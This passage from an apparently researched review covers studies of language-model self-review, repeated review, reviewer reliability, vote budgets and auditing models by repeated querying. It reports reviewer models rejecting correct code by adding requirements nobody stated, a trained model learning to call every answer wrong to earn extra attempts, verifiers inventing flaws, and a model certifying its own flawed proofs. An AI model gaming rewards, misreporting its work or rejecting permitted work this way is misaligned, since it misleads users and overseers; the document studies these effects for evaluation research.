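The wording of the review instruction also affected the balance between helpful and harmful changes. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reviewing the same first answers to BoolQ questions. Two instructions encouraged the model to keep its answer, two encouraged it to switch, and one was neutral. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least. Stronger encouragement to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. An older study, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), reported gains for every model it tested when the prompt was neutral and the temperature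 was zero. Zhang's results suggest that neutral wording reduces the loss of accuracy but doesn't guarantee a gain.

### Reviewing only some of the answers

Since review both helps and harms, a system could review only the answers most likely to benefit. Zhang trained small classifiers to choose these answers from the first response alone, using signals such as its token probabilities and whether the software could read the final answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective review raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective review left it at 56.1% because the classifier blocked the helpful changes.

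Zhang calls these selection results exploratory because the surviving files do not prove that the training and test questions were always separate. Zhang also discloses that complete paired records exist for only two of the 82 combinations, both on GSM8K, and that the combinations did not all use the same prompts or decoding settings. In one of the two, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, about half of the first chains of thought hit the length limit before finishing. A separate set of plots shows Llama-3.1-70B falling from 35.5% to 8.3% on GSM8K, whereas the main table shows it rising to 36.1%, and Zhang could not establish how the two runs are related.

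The broad pattern that review helps some models and hurts others doesn't depend on any one of these figures. The size of the effect for a particular model is much less certain.

### Tasks on which a second look pays

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) is more favourable to self-review. The researchers chose tasks on which they expected a second pass to be useful. One was SAT, which requires the model to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them is hard, but anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting the values. Multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam were at the other extreme, because they are difficult to answer and nearly as difficult to check.

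They report each transition as a share of all questions. Converted into recovery and harm rates, their results are:

| Model | SAT, before → after | Recovery | Harm | Last Exam, before → after | Recovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 50% | 6% | 10% → 13% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 74% | 0% | 11% → 14% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 68% | 1% | 14% → 20% | 17% | 63% |
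| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 58% | 1% | 17% → 24% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97% → 100% | 100% | 0% | 34% → 35% | 16% | 27% |

(Gemini Pro stands for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on SAT and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the exam.)

On SAT, review corrected at least half of the errors and made almost no right answers wrong, which is strong evidence that a model can improve its answers without outside help. On the exam, accuracy also rose for all five models, but four of them changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku's final answer was right 23% of the time when its first answer was right and 12% of the time when its first was wrong, so being right at first made only a modest difference. Many of the first right answers were probably lucky guesses.

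The two tests also used different procedures. For SAT, the model revised its answer directly, while for the exam it first wrote a critique, so some of the difference in harm could come from the critique. Stav and colleagues compared review only with the first answer, so their results don't show how much a longer first attempt would have helped.

Comparing tasks within one benchmark avoids the first of these problems. BIG-Bench Extra Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each task for how much reasoning it needs and how easy its answers are to verify. The average gain from review correlated with verifiability at 0.65 and with the need for reasoning at 0.54. On tasks rated low on both, such as recommending films, review did little or made the results worse.

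Some tasks, such as the word game Codenames, have no single right answer. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Claude Haiku reviewed its clues, it replaced them in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. None of the other four models did worse after review.

### Why accuracy does not show the effect on stability

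Review makes repeated answers more stable only if it moves different first answers to the same final answer. Accuracy figures can't show whether that happens.

Take the 70/30 question again, on which two single runs agree 58% of the time, and suppose the 70% answer is right. The table shows what different reviewers would do to that figure:

| Effect of the review on this question | Right after review | Two runs agree |
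|---|---|---|
| Keeps every answer | 70% | 58% |
| Corrects 60% of wrong answers, spoils 5% of right ones | 84.5% | 74% |
| Corrects 20% of wrong answers, spoils 20% of right ones | 62% | 53% |
| Corrects 5% of wrong answers, spoils 80% of right ones | 15.5% | 74% |

A reviewer that approves every answer always gives the same verdict, but the answers remain as unstable as before. A reviewer that changes right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones at the same rate makes the answers less stable. The second and fourth reviewers improve stability equally, although one makes the model's answers mostly right and the other makes them mostly wrong.

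A majority vote of three would raise agreement on this question to 66%, because voting favours the most common answer. Review does not inherently favour that answer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that self-reflection made ChatGPT less inclined to follow the majority answer. This sometimes lowered accuracy, and tended to do so when the first answers were already reliably right.

The four transitions also leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. If the correct answer is 25 and a model changes its answer from 40 to 35, this counts as a wrong answer that stayed wrong, even though a user who runs the procedure twice sees a different number.

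### Where repeated review settles

With more than one round, small tendencies add up. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, describe the process with a simple model. If accuracy before a round is A, accuracy after it is

A′ = A(1 − H) + (1 − A)R.

Accuracy stops changing when the answers lost in a round equal the answers gained, so AH = (1 − A)R. Solving for A gives the limit

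L = R / (R + H).

Each round of review multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − R − H. For Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, the limit is 0.350/(0.350 + 0.054), or about 86.5%. The model starts above the limit, at 89.3%, so review lowers its accuracy. One round brings it to 88.2%, as Zhang measured, and five would bring it within about 0.2 points of the limit. Llama-3.1-8B's rates on GSM8K give a limit of about 65%, well above its scores before and after one review.

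The formula for the limit does not include the initial accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested this by giving Llama-3-8B sets of first answers with accuracies from 0% to 100%, and repeated review brought them all to the same final accuracy. Across eight older models and eight tests, accuracy over five rounds closely followed the predicted curves.

The result rests on three assumptions:

- The model sees only the latest answer, so earlier rounds have no further influence.
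- The harm and recovery rates stay the same from round to round.
- The average rates describe the whole set of questions, even though individual questions differ.

The last one matters most for stability. Suppose half the questions in a test are ones on which review corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils none, and the other half are ones on which it spoils 40% of right answers and corrects none. Each question has two possible answers, and the model starts at 50% on both halves. Average accuracy is 50% in every round, and the overall harm and recovery rates are both 20% in the first round. If those averages applied to every question, answers would keep flipping and two runs would agree only half the time. In fact, the model ends up always right on one half and always wrong on the other, and two runs always agree. (The overall rates don't stay constant either. They drop to 12% in the second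 round.)

Even where the assumptions hold, individual answers can keep changing after accuracy levels off. At Llama-3.1-70B's limit of 86.5% accuracy, each round of review would still turn 4.7% of all answers from right to wrong and another 4.7% from wrong to right, so almost one answer in ten would change while accuracy stayed the same.

In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) derived the same limit for single questions, where it makes more sense, and tested it on a much larger scale. They ran a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, 64 times on each of 60 AIME problems, with up to 80 rounds of checking and rewriting per run. Average accuracy per run rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 problems.

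The closest analysis covered nine problems that the model could not solve even by a vote of 128 samples. After repeated review, a majority vote across the runs solved five of them. On two of the five, most runs soon reached the right answer and stayed there. On two others, accuracy levelled off quickly, but a large share of the runs remained wrong. On the fifth, accuracy was still rising slowly after dozens of rounds.

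Voting after review can pick the right answer even when review alone leaves the runs divided. If review is more likely to correct a wrong answer to a question than to spoil a right one, repeated review brings the share of correct runs to a limit above 50%, and a large enough vote will pick the right answer. The vote can also do so when the limit is below 50%, provided the wrong answers are spread out enough that none is more common than the right one. This takes many tokens, about 10 million for one of the problems.

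The stopping rule also matters. Liu and colleagues tried an existing procedure that accepts a solution after five approvals in a row and gives up after ten rejections in a row. It solved only two of the nine problems, because the small model's verdicts were unreliable and often ended a run too early. Running a fixed number of rounds avoids relying on any single verdict.

Extra rounds of review do not help in every study. Tao and colleagues tried up to five passes on MalAlgoQA and found that nearly all the change came in the first pass. This was true whether the model reviewed its previous answer, two of its own samples or another model's answer.

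### The missing experiment

To measure directly how self-review affects stability, researchers could sample, say, 20 first answers to each question, have the model review each one separately, and compare how often the answers match before and after. Hardly anyone seems to have published such a test. The existing evidence is indirect and mixed.

Liu and colleagues' runs come closest to showing that review can make repeated answers more stable. An AIME problem has only one right answer, so when most of the 64 runs reach it, they also agree with each other. The model had rarely found that answer on its first attempt at these problems, and wrong answers to AIME problems usually vary. Agreement between runs therefore probably rose on the two problems where nearly every run succeeded, though these are a small and favourable selection.

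Tao and colleagues report how much the total accuracy of two newer models on MalAlgoQA varied over five runs. After review, the standard deviation rose from 0.27 to 0.50 points for GPT-5-mini and from 0.35 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2, while average accuracy fell by 0.4 and 1.1 points, respectively. Review may have made the results less steady, but with only five runs even a doubling could be chance. Total accuracy can also vary more even when most individual answers stay the same.

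Another of their measurements suggests the opposite. For five older models, they converted the explanation accompanying each answer into a vector and compared it with the average vector of several fresh explanations for the same question. Explanations written during review were closer to that average than first-pass ones, so they were more typical of the model and presumably more like each other. But Hoche and colleagues found that explanations with similar vectors can differ on the decisive fact, so the answers themselves may not have converged.

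Tao and colleagues measured agreement among their human annotators before and after review. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it rose from 0.82 to 0.89 for film ratings and from 0.69 to 0.73 for MalAlgoQA. Some of the second-pass annotators had reviewed other people's answers instead of their own, which could by itself have raised agreement. The paper has no equivalent figures for the models.

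Other studies measure whether a model stops editing its own text, which is easy to confuse with the stability of repeated answers. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times each. At a temperature of zero, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default temperature, 94% did so at some point, although in the last round the model still altered 44% of them, usually very slightly. Each series started from a single draft, so the experiment doesn't show whether two different drafts would end up the same.

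*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among its own solutions to coding tasks and repeated the selection three times. The standard deviation in accuracy was at most 0.6 points, but this too is a figure for all tasks together, not for individual selections. In *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025) took one answer per question and asked the model many times whether it was correct, which tests whether the verdict repeats for a fixed answer. A new run would begin with a new answer, and the model might approve that one just as consistently.

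*Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) describes methods intended to make a model's engineering documents more consistent. In one, the model names exactly three flaws in its draft and then revises it. The researchers ran an earlier version of this method, which regenerates a document until two consecutive versions are similar enough, 100 times on the same task. They had the model compare each result with an ordinary response, and it rated the new version better in 75 runs, but they did not report how closely the 100 final documents matched each other.

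## What a self-review can and cannot detect

A self-review does more than give the model another attempt only if the model can distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. The usual reason to expect this is that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Whether checking is easier depends on what the check has in common with the original solution.

### When checking is easier than answering

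Suppose a model has to solve x³ − 4x² − 7x + 10 = 0. Finding a solution takes trial and error or a long formula, but checking one takes only a few multiplications. If the model answers 4, substitution gives 64 − 64 − 28 + 10 = −18 instead of 0, so 4 is wrong. The check exposes the error because it uses none of the steps that produced the 4.

Suppose the question is how many years passed between 1 January 5 BC and 1 January AD 5, and the model wrongly assumes there was a year 0 between 1 BC and AD 1. It answers 10. To check, it counts five years from 5 BC to year 0 and five more to AD 5, and gets 10 again. AD 1 came directly after 1 BC, so the correct answer is 9. Checking again won't help, because every check relies on the same assumption. If the model makes that assumption consistently across samples, the error is self-consistent, and a vote won't expose it either.

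Substitution can also miss an incomplete answer. If the first question asks for every solution and the model gives only 5, substituting 5 gives 0 and the answer passes, although 1 and −2 are solutions too. The model has to go back over its reasoning to notice the omission.

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, combined the two kinds of check. The model first tests its answer against the conditions of the problem, then goes through its reasoning claim by claim. It revises after a failed check and accepts only an answer that passes both. Software for exact algebra and logic is available for both checks. They used 170 competition maths problems and seven model settings. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the settings and the average of all seven:

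| | GPT-5.4 mini, thinking off | DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking off | DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking on | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 22.9 | 44.1 | 88.8 | 45.6 |
| Checking the answer only | 29.4 | 61.2 | 89.4 | 54.4 |
| Rechecking the reasoning only | 70.6 | 60.6 | 86.5 | 61.4 |
| Both | 70.6 | 71.2 | 88.8 | 65.7 |

With both checks, the recovery rate was 40.3% and the harm rate 4.1%. GPT-5.4 mini accounts for most of the apparent advantage of rechecking the reasoning over checking the answer. Without that model, the averages are 59.9% and 58.6%. GPT-5.4 mini also got 50.6% of its first answers right with thinking on, so much of its gain probably came from having more room to reason, not from spotting errors.

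### Finding an error and fixing it

To review its answer successfully, a model must notice an error and then produce something better. In early studies of self-review, the model often had help noticing the error.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models review their own answers without using an answer key to decide when to stop. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Earlier studies had reported gains because their software checked each answer against the key and stopped the review once the answer was right, so a review could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's CommonSenseQA score rose to 89.7%.

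Another reported gain came from a review prompt that explained the requirements better than the first prompt did. The task was to write text that used a given list of concepts. With the original prompts, review raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues wrote a fuller first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8% and review lowered that to 75.1%.

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 chains of thought from Google's PaLM 2 on five tasks, including sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. GPT-4, the best model they tested, correctly identified the first wrong step, or reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. Human annotators without special training almost always agreed with each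 other on four of the five tasks.

To test whether errors could be fixed once found, Tyen and colleagues gave the software the location of the first wrong step. PaLM 2 then rewrote that step, usually until it differed from the original, and continued from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the restart point was random. They concluded that finding errors is the main obstacle. But marking the location also reveals that there is an error, which an ordinary reviewer has to work out.

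On harder questions, correcting errors can be the main obstacle. *mmJEE-Eval* (2025) tested models that read images as well as text on questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. On average, the models noticed an error in 52.9% of cases but corrected only 8% of the errors they noticed. A model can easily fix two words it put in the wrong order, but it may still be unable to solve a physics problem after learning that its answer is wrong.

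Knowing the right solution does not guarantee that a model can find an error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the first wrong step in students' work even when they had a correct solution for comparison.

Detection rates are hard to interpret without false-alarm rates. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and a Claude model only 10%. A reviewer that calls every answer wrong would detect 100% of its errors, so these figures alone don't show that GPT-3.5 is the better reviewer.

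Tests with planted errors probably make models look better at finding mistakes than they are, because a planted error is likely to conflict with what the model would have written itself. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model recovered from some of the errors researchers inserted into its reasoning, but all except DeepSeek's R1 still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy.

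### What training has changed

Since then, researchers have trained models specifically to check and correct themselves. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this using reinforcement learning with an answer key. The model solves a problem, judges its solution, and writes a new one only if it judged the first wrong. It earns separate rewards for correct solutions and correct judgements.

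Training greatly improved error-finding. Before it, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 14.3% of its wrong answers on MATH-500 and 57.8% of its right ones. Afterwards it recognised 76.4% and 94.2%. (The untrained model's judgements were right only 47.5% of the time, less often than coin tosses would be, so part of the gain may come from learning to give a readable verdict.)

The model's ability to fix errors improved much less. The trained model solved 80.3% of the problems at first and 82.3% after revision. At the detection rate above, it flagged about 15 wrong answers per 100 problems, but revision produced a net gain of only 2 correct answers. *S²R* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning raised the recovery rate and lowered the harm rate.

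Training a model to review its own answers requires a carefully designed reward. When Jiang and colleagues trained models to write a second answer every time, the models increasingly repeated the first. When they also applied the reward for the second answer to the judgement before it, the model learned to call every answer wrong, which always gave it another attempt.

Proofs are a harder test because they have no final number to compare with an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a model that tended to declare its own proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier could still earn a full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and inventing the flaws, so they trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws existed, which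 is easier than finding flaws.

They then trained the proof-writing model to assess itself, with 76% of the reward's weight on the proof and 24% on an accurate self-assessment. The model therefore received more reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it. The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. This took a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 reviews of each proof. When the model did not fully solve a competition problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

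Training a model to correct itself through reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that models that reasoned poorly in Korean did not learn to self-correct in that language through reinforcement learning.

The pattern seen in 2023 persists in newer models when the reviewer is not specially trained. Zou and colleagues tried four forms of plain review on DeepSeek V4 Flash with thinking on, and all four lowered its accuracy, from 88.8% to between 81.8% and 86.5%. In the other six settings, where at most 50.6% of first answers were right, plain review never lowered accuracy.

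### Applying a concept the same way twice

A reviewer whose standards differ from the writer's will raise pointless objections, so it seems desirable for a model to apply a concept the same way when it writes and when it grades. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured this generator-evaluator consistency in 10 models with 491 concepts.

In one set of 12 tests, the model produces something with a given property and then judges whether it has that property. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers its own question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models averaged 0.40 on this test and 0.89 on one where they had to give a valid example of a concept and then judge it. These scores don't depend on whether the model understands the concept correctly, so a model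 that wrongly believes there was a year 0 could still pass every test on the calendar.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. In the fitted statistical model, a consistency score 0.2 higher goes with about 25% higher odds of a mistake.

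The analysis has 440 data points, one for each combination of model and medical concept, but the result depends on differences between only ten models, four of them from OpenAI. Accounting for this weakens the evidence considerably, though the result is still significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.036). The link also weakens substantially if one of the 12 tests is left out, the one in which the model judges a correct answer with incomplete reasoning.

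A correlation like this can show that picking the most consistent of these models would not have been a safe way to avoid these mistakes, but not that consistency causes mistakes, because the models differ in many other ways. For example, a model that readily approves whatever it is shown would score well on many of the consistency tests and might also approve incomplete medical advice too easily. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated consistency from this tendency to agree.

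The result also doesn't show which concepts a given model is unsafe on. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it (p = 0.66). If firmly held false beliefs explained the link, we would expect to see it there too, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that explanation.

### Reviewers that reject correct work

Reviewers can also err in the other direction. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) paired a correct program with a buggy one for each of over 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks. Five models read the task description and one program, without running it, and judged whether the program met the description. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a fix if the answer was no.

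The table shows the results for one of the benchmarks, HumanEval, in percent:

| Model | Correct programs rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted: verdict only → with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 → 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 → 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 → 5.5 |
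| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 → 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 → 6.1 |

Asking for a fix made every model reject more correct programs and accept fewer buggy ones. More careful reasoning can't easily explain this, because the models had to give the verdict before the explanation. The request to explain and repair faults seems, on its own, to have biased the models toward reporting them.

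Jin and Chen sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 rejections of correct programs. In 48.2% of cases the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the program would fail, and in 14.1% it added a requirement that the description didn't contain. Some of these rejections may be defensible, since a short description can allow more than one reading. Even when a model correctly rejected a buggy program, its explanation named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark.

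These models are no longer current, and they reviewed reference programs rather than their own work. The prompt's effect still matters for self-review, where models are often told to find and fix problems.

### The same budget spent on votes

A self-review uses computation that could instead generate more samples. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared the two approaches using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Mirzaei counted every token the model generated for each method, including critiques, and compared the method with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens.

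None of the 36 comparisons showed a reliable advantage over voting. In 18 of them, the model inspected its own work and scored below the vote every time, and the difference was reliable in ten. These 18 included tests of Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer three times. With a 7B model, Self-Refine scored 3.6 points below the vote on GSM8K and 6.3 points below on MATH-500.

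Self-Refine also scored exactly the same as a single greedy chain of thought in five of the six combinations of model and test, although it used roughly five to six times as many tokens. So the review did little net damage in those five, and it lost to the vote because the extra tokens did not raise its scores.

Mirzaei also isolated the effect of judgement by drawing eight samples and either letting the model pick the best one or counting the answers. Accuracy in percent was:

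| Model | GSM8K, model picks | GSM8K, vote | MATH-500, model picks | MATH-500, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 71.3 | 79.3 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B | 84.0 | 89.3 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B | 90.7 | 92.7 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

At 7B parameters, the remaining gap could be due to chance. The smallest model picked the first sample about three-quarters of the time, which suggests it was hardly comparing the samples. When a different method let that model decide whether to retry, it marked its own answer correct on every question and never retried.

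Training can reverse the result. After Jiang and colleagues trained the same 1.5B model to check itself, a vote over self-corrected solutions to MATH-500 problems beat a plain vote with four times the budget, though they measured the budget in solutions, not tokens.

Comparisons at equal compute are scarce for larger models. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compares voting by Qwen3-14B with a verifier that checks a solution step by step and either certifies the answer or declines to. The verifier generated about 45,000 tokens per problem, enough for eight ordinary samples. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers it certified were right (88%), compared with 29 of 35 for the vote (83%), a difference of fewer than two answers in 35. The verifier also read about 72,000 tokens per problem. If those are counted too, the vote gets 19 samples instead of eight.

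### Reviews with outside information

A review that runs a program can use a calculation free of the model's arithmetic slips, which rereading can't provide. Ma and Zhang had three models write eight programs for each contest problem and replaced the 16-sample majority answer if at least six programs agreed on a different one. This corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and replaced no correct ones. When they applied the same rule to further chains of thought instead of programs, the answer rarely changed. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from running the code or from the models approaching the problem differently when they wrote a program.

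The gain from a tool can be small. In Zou and colleagues' tests, adding feedback from Python to an existing program-based review method raised average accuracy only from 49.1% to 50.3%. If a model writes a program that wrongly includes a year 0, the program will run without errors and return 10. To correct that answer, the model needs the fact that there was no year 0, which it could get from a search that returns a page about the calendar.

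For code, the outside information can come from tests. Jin and Chen added a filter for cases in which the reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. It overturns the rejection if the original passes and the fix fails, or if both pass and behave alike. Averaged over the five models, the false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, another benchmark. The share of buggy programs accepted rose by at most 2.5 percentage points.

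Much of that improvement follows from the design, because the benchmark's tests also determine whether its reference programs count as correct. Development teams rarely have such complete tests, and weaker ones would let more bugs through.

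## Auditing a model by asking it the same question many times

Voting and self-review use extra runs to get one better answer, whereas an auditor uses them to find out how a model behaves, for instance whether it refuses dangerous requests, leans towards a political party or favours certain brands. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes the method, in which researchers repeatedly query a system with controlled inputs and analyse the outputs, without inside knowledge or access.

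This kind of audit measures the distribution of a model's answers, and a single answer is one draw from that distribution. If a model refuses a dangerous request in 80% of runs, an auditor who asks once will record either a refusal or a harmful answer and won't learn that the model gives both. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts. The flip rate between refusing and complying rose from 7.8% at a temperature of zero to 19.4% at a temperature of 1.0.

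### Four ways to repeat a question

An auditor can send exactly the same prompt again or change something between runs. A stable result means something different in each case:

| What changes between runs | What a stable result shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The model strongly favours this answer to this wording, in this setting |
| The wording | The finding does not depend on one phrasing of the question |
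| The account, app or settings | Users in different situations get the same answer |
| The date | The behaviour has lasted |

Stability under an identical prompt is weak evidence of the other three. In Ding's GPQA data, switching to a prompt written by someone else sometimes changed the winning answer even when the vote had been nearly unanimous.

Accounts and settings matter because people rarely use a model on its own. Since 2024, ChatGPT has had a memory that can carry a user's job, location and preferences from one conversation to the next, and most of its competitors have added one too. Metaxa and Engler also point to guardrails, separate filters that alter or block prompts and replies, so two services built on the same model can answer differently. An auditor who sends questions through a developer interface from a blank account may therefore measure answers that few ordinary users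 see.

Comparing accounts still requires repeats within each account, because two single runs can differ even when the accounts make no difference at all.

Repeating a question over time can reveal unannounced changes in a model. Metaxa and Engler run AI Watchman, which sends the same queries on hundreds of topics every week. In August 2025, its results indicated that GPT-4.1 might be refusing many more prompts about Israel. A month later, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, then returned to its usual rate within a week. Metaxa and Engler acknowledge that these results don't establish a cause. But an audit run only that week would have reported a refusal rate that was soon out of date. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues raise the same risk for measurements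 of political bias.

Auditors can't collect the answers a hosted model would have given last month, so they have to record its answers over time. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) recorded 12 models' answers to more than 12,000 election questions, asked almost daily for about four months.

### Splitting a fixed number of calls

Each call costs money, so repeating one question leaves less of the budget for others. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, works out how to divide a budget of B calls into m questions with n repeats each to estimate a model's average flip rate over a large set of yes-or-no questions.

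If the model says yes to a question with probability p, its flip rate on that question is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The auditor estimates this rate as the share of runs that gave the less common answer, then averages the estimates across questions. This method can go wrong in two ways.

With too few questions, the sample may not represent the field. With too few repeats, the estimated flip rate tends to be too low, because the auditor counts whichever answer happened to come up less often. A single run always gives a flip rate of zero. If the model gives each of two answers half the time, the estimate averages 31% with five runs and 41% with 20. Adding more questions doesn't correct this, because the errors are in the same direction and don't cancel out.

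Nowak proves that the expected squared error is at most

1/(8m) + 1/(πn) + 1/(2mn).

The first term comes from the choice of questions, the second from the underestimate, and the third from random variation between runs. Since mn = B, the third term is the same for every split. The product of the first two is also fixed, at 1/(8πB), and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting 8m = πn gives

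m = √(πB/8) and n = √(8B/π).

Both grow as the square root of B, so an auditor with four times the budget should ask twice as many questions and repeat each twice as often. For 400 calls, the formulas give about 12.5 questions with 32 repeats. The square root of the error limit shows how much the exact split matters:

| Questions × repeats | Limit on the typical error |
|---|---|
| 80 × 5 | 26 percentage points |
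| 20 × 20 | 15 |
| 12 × 33 | 15 |
| 4 × 100 | 19 |

An even split of 20 by 20 is almost as good as the optimum and easier to remember.

These limits describe the worst case, because the proof assumes the largest possible underestimate, which occurs when a model splits its answers 50/50. If a model split every question 90/10, five runs would show an average flip rate of 9.8% instead of 10%, and 80 questions with five repeats would be the better design. An auditor who expects mostly stable answers should therefore lean towards more questions than Nowak's formula gives.

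The auditor can also avoid the underestimate by measuring the chance that two runs differ. Asking each question twice and counting the pairs that disagree gives an unbiased estimate of that chance, so 400 calls can cover 200 questions. This estimate will be higher than the flip rate, and two runs provide very little information about any single question.

Repeats help even less when the goal is to estimate a model's average score. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou and Wen (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. They split the variance of a model's score into σ², the part due to differences between problems, and μ, the part due to differences between runs on the same problem. Repetition can remove only μ, so it can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + μ/σ². The median of this maximum was 1.34. Unlimited repeats would therefore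 narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one.

New problems are more useful than repeated runs, but someone has to write and verify them. If a new problem costs c times as much as one more run, Zhou and Wen's best number of repeats is √(cμ/σ²). For the median model, that is about four when c is 50. They found that two or three runs are enough to estimate μ and σ².

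### Setting the number of runs from a pilot

Nowak's formula uses no information about the model under audit, whereas *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) uses a small pilot. Żatuchin developed the method for auditing which brands chatbots recommend. Its name comes from the idea of testing a die by rolling it many times.

Żatuchin divides the variation in answers into sources that need different treatment. Repeating a question averages out the randomness in token sampling. Variation from wording requires asking the question in several ways, and differences between models require estimating each model separately. Changes over time need their own test because they look like noise in a single batch of data. These sources can interact, as when one model is less consistent than others in Estonian.

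The number of runs then follows from the pilot:

1. Treat each combination of model and prompt as a cell, and run every cell about ten times.
2. Estimate two variances, V between the cells' true averages and E between runs within a cell.
3. Calculate the reliability of an average over n runs, G = V/(V + E/n). This is the share of the variance in the cell averages that reflects real differences between cells.
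4. Choose n to reach the desired reliability. G is 0.80 when E/n is a quarter of V, so n = 4E/V. For G = 0.90, n = 9E/V.

The number of brands named in each answer gave very different results for two sets of prompts:

| Data | V | E | G at five runs | Runs needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 different questions, three models | 0.414 | 0.080 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Five versions of one gift question, Gemini | 0.006 | 0.082 | 0.27 | 56 |

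The figure of 56 is close to meaningless, since the data fit anything from 19 runs to no finite number. The variation between runs is almost identical in the two rows, so Gemini's answers to the gift question were not unusually erratic. The five versions produced similar numbers of brands, so there was little difference to detect. G therefore measures how well the averages separate the cells, not how stable the answers are. It is also based only on how many brands the model named, so two runs that each list five brands count as identical even if they have none in common.

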